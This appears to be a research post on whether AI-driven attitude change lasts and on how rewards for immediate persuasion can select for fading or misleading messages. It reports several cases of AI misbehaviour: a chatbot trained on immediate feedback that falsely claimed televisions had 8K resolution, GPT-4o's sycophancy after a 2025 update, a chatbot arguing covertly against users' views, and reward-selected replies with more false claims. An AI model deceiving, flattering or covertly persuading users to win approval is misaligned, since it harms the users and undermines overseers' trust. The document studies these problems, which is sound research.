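In the 2000 presidential election, 5% to 10% of the effect remained after six weeks, so q would be 5% to 10%. If running judgments also fade and lose half their effect in six weeks, q would be 10% to 20%. Both versions fit the decay curve, and so would one in which everyone processed the advertisements the same way but remembered some of them longer. The surveys measured how fast the average effect fell, not how individual voters reached their opinions.

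Asking people for their opinion right after a message may affect whether they form an attitude then or later. Kumkale and Albarracín cite Mackie and Asuncion's (1990) argument that people are more likely to build a new attitude later if they did not form one when they received the message. An immediate question makes them form one, so it could help the effect last even if they later forget their answer. Tappin and Hewitt tested for this after three days and found no sign of it.

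But even people who have stated an opinion sometimes rebuild it later. In the experiments that Kumkale and Albarracín reviewed, participants reported their attitude right after the message, and in some conditions they later agreed with it more, although they had received no new information. One explanation they offer is that a person stores only one earlier judgment but several arguments. The judgment would come to mind first while it is recent, and the arguments would gain influence over time.

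### Effects that grow

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and found that its effect on their opinions was larger after nine weeks than after five days. They called this the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people first reject a message because something discredits it, such as an untrustworthy source or a note that its conclusion is false, but later remember the arguments without connecting them to what discredited the message.

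Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets on discredited messages, mostly from experiments with students. On average, agreement with these messages rose by 0.08 standard deviations between the first measurement and the second. Agreement also rose by 0.08 in control groups that received no message, so the average is not evidence that the messages became more persuasive over time. Over the same period, agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21.

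Another comparison in the same analysis looks more favourable to the sleeper effect. The difference between people who received a discredited message and people who received none was 0.19 at first and 0.30 later. This is weak evidence, because the intervals overlap and the two figures come partly from different experiments.

Agreement rose more clearly when two conditions held together:

- People learned that the message was unreliable only after they had received its arguments.
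- They were well placed to think about the arguments, because the message was repeated, the topic affected them, or they already knew a good deal about it.

Agreement then rose by about 0.25 standard deviations (95% interval 0.15 to 0.36). Subtracting the 0.08 in the control groups leaves about 0.17, or roughly 4 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. In one sentence of the paper's discussion, the discrediting information comes first, but in the results and tables it consistently comes last.

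The best-known version of the effect, in which people forget an untrustworthy source, has the weakest support. When people learned about such a source after the message, agreement rose by 0.09, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.21. When they were given a note that the message was false, agreement rose by 0.22. These notes always came after the message, so the effects of their content and position are hard to separate, but they still tended to produce a larger rise than untrustworthy sources revealed afterwards.

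Some of the evidence on causes fits the theory. In 11 data sets, the rise was smaller where more participants could still recall what had discredited the message. The rise was also larger where the message initially had little effect, as expected if people had suppressed a persuasive argument. Regression to the mean can produce the same pattern, and Kumkale and Albarracín acknowledge that it may be partly a statistical necessity. Chance errors were probably large, because the group with the discredited message typically had only 27 people.

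People can forget weak arguments as well as untrustworthy sources. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento, 2017) describes a sleeper effect in which people first notice that an expert's arguments are weak and later remember mainly the expert. The cue, here the expert, outlasts the arguments, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the elaboration-likelihood model.

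Because of the sleeper effect, an evaluator who finds no immediate effect cannot rule out a later one, particularly if a warning followed the persuasive message. The sleeper effect is unlikely to matter for ordinary messages, since Coppock found no such delayed effects.

### Kinds of argument in AI conversations

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, is one of the few studies to compare kinds of argument in AI conversations over several months. Its results need more caution than those of the published experiments because a thesis does not go through a journal's peer review. Participants discussed free trade or legal markets for kidneys with a chatbot that used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The chatbot appealed to good consequences, moral duties or emotions, or told a story. Participants reported their attitudes immediately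 afterwards and again after 1, 7 and 18 weeks.

All four approaches changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained after a week. After seven weeks, only stories still had an effect. The thesis reports a lasting change at 18 weeks for all the conversations together, not for stories in particular. Its abstract gives no sample size or effect sizes and mentions no control group, so the results can't be used to calculate retention ratios or compared directly with the AI experiments that had a control group.

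"Only stories remained effective" is also weaker than it sounds. An effect can be significant for one kind of argument and not for the others even if all four are equally large. Suppose each has the same true effect and the sample is so small that each has a 30% chance of reaching significance. The probability that exactly one does is

4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ = 41%

The thesis found no interaction between argument type and people's decision-making style, but that doesn't test whether the effects of stories lasted longer than those of other arguments. The combined change at 18 weeks suggests that other kinds of argument may also have had lasting effects, which were detectable only when more participants were analyzed together.

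In the thesis, participants who remembered the conversation vividly had also changed their attitudes more, but accurate memory of the argument made no difference. People may have updated their opinion during the conversation and then forgotten the details, but it is equally possible that those who were persuaded found the conversation more memorable. Maertens and colleagues found that accurate memory did matter, but they studied recognising manipulation, which requires remembered knowledge in a way that stating an opinion does not.

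### Judging a message before the follow-up

An evaluator who has only the message can make one prediction with some confidence. If people see the message once, the topic is new to them, and the effect depends mainly on who is speaking, most of the speaker's influence is likely to fade, possibly within a day. From most other signs, the evaluator can only guess how long the effect will last. For example, a story's effect may last longer than a statistic's, but the effects of some statistics also last well.

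Signs measured in people, such as recall or certainty, would also have to predict differences between messages before they could replace a late measurement. Maertens and colleagues found that participants who remembered more resisted better, which helps to predict who will keep an effect. But an evaluator usually wants to know which message will keep its effect, and a message that everyone remembers can still lose most of it.

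Even a good sign would leave a wide margin. Suppose retention ratios vary between messages with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is plausible given Coppock's results, and that a sign has a correlation of 0.5 with them. The typical error of a prediction is then

25 × √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 22 percentage points

compared with 25 without the sign. Consider again the two messages with immediate effects of 10 and 6 pp and retention ratios of 30% and 60%. If these ratios are only predictions from such a sign, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the message with the smaller immediate effect has only about a 59% chance of being ahead after a month. Such a prediction can help an evaluator decide which messages to follow up first, but it is barely better than a coin toss for choosing between these two.

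## Whether repeated contact builds up a lasting effect

Most of the experiments so far delivered a message or conversation only once. But campaigns repeat their advertisements, and many people use the same chatbot every day, so people can be exposed again before the earlier effect has faded. Repetition can sustain an effect that would otherwise disappear. Whether the effect can also grow depends largely on whether a small part of each exposure's effect is permanent, which few experiments have run long enough to measure.

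### How fading effects add up

Suppose each contact changes attitudes by e, and a share ρ of that effect remains when the next contact comes. Right after the second contact the total is e + ρe, and after the third it is e + ρe + ρ²e. If ρ is below 1, the total approaches a ceiling:

total = e ÷ (1 − ρ)

If each weekly contact adds 1 pp and 40% of the effect remains from one week to the next, the total effect can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 pp. It reaches 1.6 pp after four contacts, and from then on each new contact mostly replaces what has faded. If the contacts stop, less than 0.1 pp remains four weeks later.

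More frequent contact raises the maximum combined effect because less of the effect fades between contacts. An advertising effect with a half-life of four days keeps 84% of its size each day, so a steady daily campaign levels off at about 6.3 times the effect of a single day. About 91% of that total comes from the last two weeks. On these assumptions, a candidate who had advertised every day for two years would be hardly better off on election day than one who had started two weeks before.

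The result changes if a tenth of each effect never fades and the other nine tenths fade as before. The table shows the total right after the latest weekly contact, again assuming each contact adds 1 pp.

| Contacts | Everything fades | A tenth is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 pp | 1.0 pp |
| 4 | 1.6 pp | 1.9 pp |
| 8 | 1.7 pp | 2.3 pp |
| 26 | 1.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| 52 | 1.7 pp | 6.7 pp |

After a year the totals differ by a factor of four, but an experiment with one contact and a follow-up a week later would have to distinguish 0.40 pp from 0.46 pp, which no realistic survey could do. A better design is to make eight contacts and measure the effect four weeks after the last one. About 0.04 pp would remain if everything fades and 0.84 pp if a tenth is permanent. Detecting that 0.80 pp difference would still take a large sample, but the difference is about eight times as large as it would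 be four weeks after a single contact.

The table also assumes that the eighth contact works as well as the first, which is doubtful. People may have heard the argument already, and those it can persuade may have changed their minds. Suppose each contact has only 80% of the effect of the one before. The permanent part then levels off at 0.5 pp, and after eight contacts the total is 0.8 pp, less than after the first. But repetition could also slow the fading, since booster messages improve memory. The formula is therefore a starting point for an estimate, and only experiments can establish how e and ρ change with repetition.

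### Partisan news over several weeks

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure this. It reports three experiments using material in the style of Fox News, a conservative American broadcaster, and MSNBC, a liberal one. The control groups got entertainment, such as an article about grocery shopping.

The first experiment began with more than 7,000 people in 2017 and surveyed them up to three times, a week apart. An article against legalising marijuana, presented as Fox News, made opinions more conservative by 0.13 standard deviations at first. Two weeks later the estimate was 0.21, but the two intervals overlap widely, so the effect probably did not grow. An article in favour of legalisation, presented as MSNBC, had no detectable effect at any point.

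Participants in this experiment could choose another article in the second week, so the later results do not measure the effect of a single reading. The first article did not noticeably influence that choice, and only about a third chose the same outlet again. Baum and colleagues did not preregister their analysis of this experiment, but they did preregister the next two experiments, which gave participants no new material in the second week.

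Those two experiments, in 2021, were about breaking up large technology companies. Participants chose which of nine listed companies they wanted the government to break up. The table shows how much the average number chosen differed from the control group's, with 95% intervals for the later effects.

| Material | Immediate effect | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News articles | −0.21 | close to 0 |
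| MSNBC articles | +0.17 | +0.24 (0.05 to 0.44) |
| Fox News video | −0.31 | −0.11 (−0.29 to 0.06) |
| MSNBC video | +0.49 | +0.23 (0.05 to 0.40) |

Retention after a week was therefore about 37% and 47% for the two videos, close to the 40% in the example above. For the articles, it was around zero in one case and above 100% in the other, mostly because the estimates are imprecise. The ratios are also rough because the immediate effects include people who never returned, and fewer than 40% of participants came back in the article experiment.

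The video results do not support Baum and colleagues' suggestion that changes in specific preferences, such as which companies to break up, last better than changes in general attitudes. On a general index of attitudes to technology companies, 55% of the Fox News effect and 78% of the MSNBC effect remained. Baum and colleagues made the suggestion because more of the later effects on the break-up question were statistically significant, but the effects on the general index were small to begin with, which is why the later ones were not significant.

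The experiments could neither detect a cumulative effect nor rule one out. In the first experiment, part of the sample received a randomly assigned article in each of the first two weeks. Three kinds of article each week made nine combinations, none with more than 148 people. The 95% interval for the effect of two Fox News articles ran from about −5 to 5.7 times the effect of one.

Baum and colleagues then calculated how many participants a better experiment would need to have an 80% chance of detecting accumulation. Even if the second Fox News article added as much as the first, an experiment with only three groups would need 12,146 people, and one with all nine combinations would need 36,439.

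Fading makes the task even harder. If 40% of the first article's effect remains when people read the second, the two together have 1.4 times the effect of one, and researchers have to detect the extra 0.4. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of that difference, so the three-group experiment would need roughly 76,000 people. Baum and colleagues conclude that experiments alone can't answer the question at a realistic cost, and that researchers would have to add strong modelling assumptions.

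Earlier research gives some reason to expect diminishing returns. Baum and colleagues cite Levendusky (2013), who found that several doses of like-minded partisan news polarised readers more than one dose, although the second dose added less than the first. They also cite Lecheler and de Vreese (2013), whose results suggest that repetition may add nothing. The pandemic fact-checks fit this pattern, since their effect disappeared even among people who saw them repeatedly.

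The effect of repeated help can also look more lasting than it is if researchers measure people only while they are receiving the help. In a four-week study of AI assistance in spotting misinformation, people judged claims more accurately with the AI's help, but the improvement did not carry over to judgements they made alone. Spotting falsehoods is a skill, not an attitude, so this is only indirect evidence about persuasion.

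### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

A chatbot that people already use could repeat an argument for months at little cost. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of repetition in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 participants. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

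Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

These results don't show that one conversation has a more lasting effect than eight weeks of hints. The open conversation came after the period of ordinary use. If participants gave their opinions soon afterwards, the 0.36 is an immediate effect, and most of it may have faded within weeks, as the effects of other AI conversations about policy have. The covert effect is what had built up and remained over two months. To compare how long the effects last, researchers would need to follow up both groups at the same delay after their last persuasive contact.

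The experiment does test whether frequent use of a chatbot adds up to a large change, and for this policy it did not. The estimate is small even allowing for sampling error. Assuming that the three groups were about equal in size and that earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.09 standard deviations. The upper end is a quarter of the effect of the open conversation.

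The reason for the small effect is less clear. A chatbot that waits for an economic policy to come up may get few chances to argue, and a user who asked for help with a tax form may not have read a political aside closely. Each argument may also have had a moderate effect that faded before the next one. If contacts were rare, a chatbot that steered conversations towards the topic could have a larger effect, but rapid fading would limit the total effect even then. The number of persuasive exchanges each participant had, and the time since the last one, would help distinguish these explanations.

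Politeness may account for some of the gap as well, because only the open conversation made it obvious what the researchers were interested in.

The open conversation's effect is about 2.7 times that of the Fox News article on marijuana, so an experiment on accumulation could use far fewer people. Researchers could test repeated open AI conversations on the same policy with about 10,000 participants, compared with 76,000 for the news experiment. That is expensive, but Hackenburg and colleagues have already run experiments with tens of thousands of conversations.

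### How much persuasive contact people receive

A machine could offset decay by repeating its conversations as often as the effect fades. Suppose it talks with a person once a month, each conversation has an immediate effect of 10 pp, and 39% of the effect remains when the next one comes (about what Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025). The person's opinion would eventually stay between 6 and 16 pp above its starting point for as long as the conversations continued. But the person would have to keep taking part, and each conversation would have to work as well as the first.

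The evidence is weakest on whether people would take part in repeated contact. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientist John Zaller in separating two steps that persuasion requires, receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments mainly measure acceptance, because they pay participants to receive the message.

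Repeated text messages may have little effect on average because few of them start a conversation. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the Democratic firm Vector Political sent over 3 million text messages during the 2026 American midterm campaign. By its own count, these led to over 35,000 conversations with voters, or about one for every 86 messages. If each conversation changed an opinion by 10 pp, the average effect would be about 0.12 pp per message sent. If every voter received a weekly message and 40% of the effect remained from one week to the next, the total effect would level off at about 0.2 pp. If a tenth of each message's effect were permanent and later messages worked as well as the first, the total would reach about 0.8 pp after a year.

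Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuader, its influence should be visible by now, and it is not. Average effects of a few tenths of a point would explain why. Effects that small would also be invisible in an election result, so their absence from the headlines is weak evidence that they are zero. Covert campaigns also struggle to reach people. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the analysis firm Graphika examined three China-linked groups of accounts on X before the midterms and found that most of their attention came from their own circles. One of the researchers CNA interviewed cautioned that other attempts may not have come to light yet.

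Averages hide the people who receive a lot of contact. Baum and colleagues point out that the regular audience for partisan news may be small but still matter, because it is unusually active in politics. In their experiments, effects seemed to last longer among people who preferred partisan news to entertainment, although the estimates for these subgroups are imprecise. But these people choose their sources and often already agree with them, which leaves less room for further persuasion.

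Someone who talks to the same chatbot every day is already in regular contact with it and did not choose it for its politics. Kalla's covert chatbot had access to such users and persuaded them very little in eight weeks. For an evaluator, the number of persuasive exchanges is therefore a better measure of exposure than the number of users or hours of use. That number could rise quickly if a system learned to bring up the subject unprompted.

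## What a reward for immediate change selects

When messages differ in how fast their effects fade, a system rewarded for immediate change can choose messages with less lasting effect than others it could have used. How much lasting effect is lost depends on how strongly immediate and lasting effects are correlated across the available messages.

### How selection changes the lasting effect

For each message i, let Eᵢ be the immediate effect, rᵢ the retention ratio after one month, and Lᵢ = rᵢ × Eᵢ the lasting effect. Suppose a system starts by using all its messages equally often. Training then changes how often it uses each one, in proportion to how far the message's immediate effect is above or below the average. If s is the strength of this selection, the averages change as follows:

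change in average E = s × Var(E)

change in average L = s × Cov(L, E)

Var(E) measures how much the immediate effects differ between messages, and Cov(L, E) measures whether lasting and immediate effects rise together. Dividing the second line by the first gives the lasting effect gained for each point of immediate effect gained:

slope = Cov(L, E) ÷ Var(E)

This is also the slope of the straight line that best predicts the messages' lasting effects from their immediate effects. If the slope is negative, training improves the score but makes the lasting effect smaller.

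When every message has the same retention ratio r, the slope is r, and decay leaves the ranking unchanged. When retention ratios differ but are unrelated to the immediate effect, the slope is the average ratio. The system will sometimes pick a message that fades quickly, but on average it still gains. The danger arises when messages with larger immediate effects retain a smaller share of them.

In an invented example, message style A has an immediate effect of 12 percentage points and style B has one of 8.

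| | Immediate effect | Lasting effect if A keeps 10% and B keeps 30% | Lasting effect if both keep 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 12 pp | 1.2 pp | 1.8 pp |
| Style B | 8 pp | 2.4 pp | 1.2 pp |
| Slope | – | −0.3 | +0.15 |

Suppose the system uses styles A and B equally often before training and only A afterwards. Its average immediate effect rises by 20%, from 10 to 12 pp. If 15% of each style's effect lasts, the average lasting effect also rises by 20%, from 1.5 to 1.8 pp. If 10% of A's effect and 30% of B's lasts, the average lasting effect falls by a third, from 1.8 to 1.2 pp. The developer can't tell from the immediate ratings which of the two has happened.

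Splitting the immediate effect into the part that lasts and the part that fades (F) shows how much has to go wrong before selection does harm:

E = L + F

Cov(L, E) = Var(L) + Cov(L, F)

Because Var(L) is never negative, the slope can be negative only if messages with a larger fading part tend to have a smaller lasting part, and this tendency is strong enough to outweigh Var(L). In the harmful case above, style A's effect fades by 10.8 pp and style B's by 5.6 pp, while B has the larger lasting part.

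Such a trade-off is plausible because conversations are short, and a chatbot that uses its replies to flatter the participant has fewer left for arguments. But it isn't inevitable, since a clear explanation may be immediately more convincing and easier to remember. If the two parts vary independently, selection raises both, but mainly the one that varies more. With a standard deviation of 1 pp for the lasting part and 3 pp for the fading part, the slope is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1, so nine tenths of any improvement in the score would be gone a month later.

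An early reward can also miss most of the possible gain without doing any harm on average. Suppose half of a large set of messages are in style A and half in style B, with retention ratios of 10% and 30%. Within each style, the immediate effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 pp. The slope is now slightly positive, about 0.05, because within each style, messages with larger immediate effects also have larger later effects. The table shows the result of an optimizer keeping only 1% of the messages.

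| Messages kept | Average immediate effect | Average lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 pp | 1.8 pp |
| Top 1% by immediate effect | about 19 pp | about 2.0 pp |
| Top 1% by lasting effect | about 15 pp | about 4.6 pp |

Selecting on the immediate effect nearly doubles the score but adds only 0.2 pp to the lasting effect, because about 98% of the messages it keeps are in style A. The more selective an optimizer is, the more its choice depends on the few messages with extreme scores. An evaluator who finds a positive slope among ordinary messages still has to check the ones the system selects.

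### Whether stronger messages fade faster

Real messages give mixed evidence on whether an early lead lasts. Research on stories and statistics suggests that statistics have the larger effect at first, but stories overtake them within a day. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, AI persuaders kept their lead over human persuaders for a median of ten months. The lead shrank from 5.6 to 1.5 percentage points, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.27 between the two groups.

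The inoculation experiments by Maertens and colleagues fall in between, because the text's effect faded faster than the video's but was still slightly larger after 29 days.

None of these results gives the slope an evaluator needs, which is the one across the messages a particular system can produce.

Estimating that slope from retention ratios is risky because the immediate effect is the denominator of the ratio. Suppose many messages all have a true immediate effect of 8 pp and a true lasting effect of 2 pp, so every true retention ratio is 25%. If one message's immediate effect is measured by chance as 10 pp and another's as 6 pp, and their follow-up estimates are correct, their ratios appear to be 20% and 33%. Across many messages, stronger messages then seem to fade faster, although all of them have the same true effects.

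It is safer to plot the lasting effects against the immediate effects, both in percentage points. Chance errors in the immediate effects then flatten the slope, but they don't turn a positive slope negative if the errors are independent. Measuring the immediate effects again in a new sample removes most of the problem.

### A reward model that selects persuasive replies

The closest real case is the persuasion reward model in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. At each turn, the chatbot wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, depending on the experiment, and the participant saw the one with the largest predicted effect on their belief. The chatbot itself did not learn, so all of the improvement came from selecting replies by their predicted immediate effect.

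This selection raised the immediate effect by an average of 2.32 pp in two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 to about 9 pp, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. In models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variation to choose from. This fits the formula, in which the gain in the score depends on Var(E).

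The researchers also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This increased persuasion by 0.26 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This may be because a single participant's change of opinion is mostly chance, so many of the selected conversations may have been ordinary ones with participants who would have answered differently the second time anyway.

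It is only partly clear what the reward model selected. In the open models, it increased the number of checkable factual claims by 1.15 per conversation. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the study, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 pp figure comes from comparing strategies, while the reward model chose among replies that followed the same strategy. Still, it suggests that most of the gain came from something other than the number of claims.

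The selected replies were also slightly less accurate. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points, or about one more false claim in every eight conversations if each contains six claims. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

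An immediate reward does little to discourage false claims. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants might change their minds again if they later discover that a claim was false, but the immediate rating comes too early to include that, and nobody has tested how often it happens.

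It is unknown how long the added 2.32 pp lasts. The paper's one-month retention ratio comes from its first experiment, in which no chatbot used the reward model. The researchers introduced the reward model in the second experiment and report no follow-up for that experiment or the third. The ratio was therefore measured only in ordinary GPT-4o conversations, and applying it to the selected replies assumes that their effect lasts equally well, which an evaluator would want to test.

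If the smaller Llama model's original effect of 6 percentage points kept 39% of its size after a month, as GPT-4o's effect did, 2.3 points would remain. With the reward model, the effect starts at 9 points and needs to keep only 26% to leave the same amount. Retention would have to fall by more than a third before selection made the effect after a month smaller. That is possible, but it would be a large change for replies that come from the same model and follow the same strategy.

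The commercial models have much less margin. If their effect rises from 10 to 10.63 pp, a fall in retention from 39% to below 37% cancels the whole gain. No realistic follow-up could detect such a small fall, so an evaluator could not say with any confidence whether the selection had increased or reduced the lasting effect.

For the open models, a follow-up could test whether the added effect lasts. If 39% of it also remained after a month, that would be 0.9 pp. Assuming a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 between baseline and later answers, an experiment would need about 4,300 returning participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is a large sample, but the second experiment had 27,605 participants in all.

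A cheaper check would use existing data. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the reward model on conversations from the first experiment. They also followed up with that experiment's GPT-4o participants a month after the conversations, so they could compare the predicted effect of each conversation with the participant's later answers. A strong relationship would be encouraging but not conclusive, because people who are easier to persuade may have both a higher predicted change and a higher rating a month later. The first experiment also assigned the eight persuasion strategies at random, so its follow-up could show whether the strategy with the largest immediate effect still had the largest effect after a month. However, the differences between strategies were small and may be undetectable by then.

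### Judgements made under time pressure

Systems trained on other kinds of feedback provide more evidence that scores can mislead when people give them too quickly or too soon. None of these cases involved persuasion on political issues or measured whether an attitude faded.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied judges who had little time. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and the judges had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In another, they had ten minutes to judge a computer program.

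After the training, people approved 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, depending on the reward model, and 14.3 points more of the programs. The share of correct answers and programs barely increased. People also accepted more of the wrong ones. With one reward model, the share of wrong answers that people judged correct rose from 41% to 65%.

These figures no longer count as good evidence. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading answers. The other experiments have not been refuted in the same way, but an evaluator shouldn't quote the increases of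 6 to 14 points as the normal result of such training.

Even if the results had held up, they would have concerned a different problem from decay, because the correct answer already existed when people gave their judgement, and they might have found it with more time. In a persuasion experiment, more time at the end of the conversation would not reveal what the participant will think ten months later.

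### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

A better-known example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI completed on 25 April 2025 in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used every week. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

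OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. By this account, the episode is a clear case of rewarding a system too early.

OpenAI's longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed within days and makes the case less clear. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including to memory and data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer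 agreeable answers.

The weight of different rewards was therefore at least as important as their timing. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, so the fault could be detected early. The thumbs-up rating measured whether users liked an answer, and people tend to like flattery. Users might have given lower ratings a week later, but OpenAI published no such ratings. Its explanation also gives no figures for estimating how much each change contributed.

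The episode is more informative about testing. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and use of the model. The results were good, and OpenAI launched the update despite doubts from its testers. But a test that uses the same kind of rating as the reward will tend to approve whatever the reward has selected, and OpenAI had no separate test for sycophancy at that stage.

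The same applies to persuasion. If a developer trains a system on attitude change measured minutes after the conversation and then evaluates it the same way, good results show that the training worked as intended, but they are no evidence that the lasting effect has improved, even if the evaluation uses new participants and topics.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful experiment on feedback that comes too early, because it directly compared early and later ratings. *RLHS* argues that a person who rates advice before acting on it has to predict how things will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. A chatbot rewarded for the early rating therefore gains by making people too optimistic, even if they later regret their decision.

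The main test was a simulated shop. A customer needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had three products to choose from. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. Liang and colleagues scored the outcome as follows:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid

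The researchers trained two versions of a chatbot with simulated customers, played by a larger language model. One version received feedback right after the customer's decision, and the other received it after the customer had learned something about the outcome, such as whether the product had the required feature. The researchers call the second method hindsight simulation, because a model generated the outcomes and nobody had to wait for them. That model did not need access to the conversation, so the chatbot could not improve its reward by making the outcome sound better.

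Training the chatbot on immediate feedback made simulated customers more satisfied but gave them worse outcomes, eventually worse than if they had bought nothing. The chatbot had learned to exaggerate. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the version trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested both versions on 200 people, half with each. Participants rated the chatbot on a scale from 1 to 5 after deciding. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

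| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly equal. The published standard deviations imply a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.2 to 0.3 points, so a developer with only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. After the outcome, the version trained with hindsight was rated more than a point higher.

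Participants who gave higher first ratings tended to have better outcomes with the version trained with hindsight, but the researchers found no significant relationship for the version trained on immediate feedback. With about 100 people per version, the study may have missed one. Still, the result is consistent with the concern that a rating that predicts outcomes well for an ordinary chatbot may stop doing so once training has taught a system to raise the rating itself.

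Two features of the experiment probably make the effect larger than it would be elsewhere. Participants had no source of information except the chatbot, while real shoppers can read a label or another website. Participants could also ask only a few fixed questions, and the researchers had prepared the answers. The direction of the difference is convincing, but its size is a poor guide to what would happen in a real shop.

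The experiment also provides little evidence about how quickly attitudes fade. The second rating came minutes after the first and was lower because participants had learned that the chatbot misled them. People whose opinion on a policy drifts back over several months may never learn anything like that. A chatbot could make only true claims, pass every test like the one Liang and colleagues used, and still change people's opinions for less than a week.

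The solution is also harder to transfer. A model simulating the outcome of a purchase only has to compare the product's features with the customer's requirement. Simulating a follow-up on a policy would require it to predict what the participant will remember, read and hear in the meantime, with no list of features to check the prediction against.

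## Using the late measurement as the reward

A developer who can't simulate the follow-up can wait for it and reward the system only for the attitude change that remains months later. This reward measures the outcome that matters, but the remaining change is small, the follow-up ratings arrive late, and some participants never give them.

### A weaker signal

In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect of AI conversations fell from 12.9 to 1.9 pp after a median of ten months. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, the number of ratings has to rise by a factor of

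(12.9 ÷ 1.9)² ≈ 46

Only 69% of participants returned, so a developer has to recruit about 67 times as many people.

This calculation assumes that ratings are equally noisy at both times, which is optimistic because opinions drift away from the baseline. If the correlation with the baseline falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the factor of 67 becomes about 119. The late effect is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.3 pp. At the low end, the late measurement would need 1,040 times as many ratings as the early one, and at the high end 15 times as many, even before accounting for dropout.

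The table shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, if ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 with the baseline.

| Comparison | Immediate rating | Ten-month rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI conversation and neutral chat | 21 | 980 returning, 1,430 recruited |
| Two versions, one 10% more persuasive | 2,100 | 98,000 returning, 143,000 recruited |

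The second comparison is closer to what a learning system has to do, and it assumes both versions keep the same share of their effect. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, the 14-minute conversations alone would cost about £6,000 per version with immediate ratings and £400,000 with ten-month ratings.

A training algorithm makes many small adjustments from noisy scores rather than testing each version for significance, and much of the noise cancels out. But it would need about 46 times as many late ratings as early ones to learn equally reliably. The persuasion reward model from 2025 learned from 56,283 conversations. With ten-month ratings, it would need about 3.8 million, if differences between conversations shrink as much as the average effect did.

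### Results for a system no longer in use

A developer who updates a system every week goes through about 43 versions in ten months, so the first late ratings apply to a version replaced long ago.

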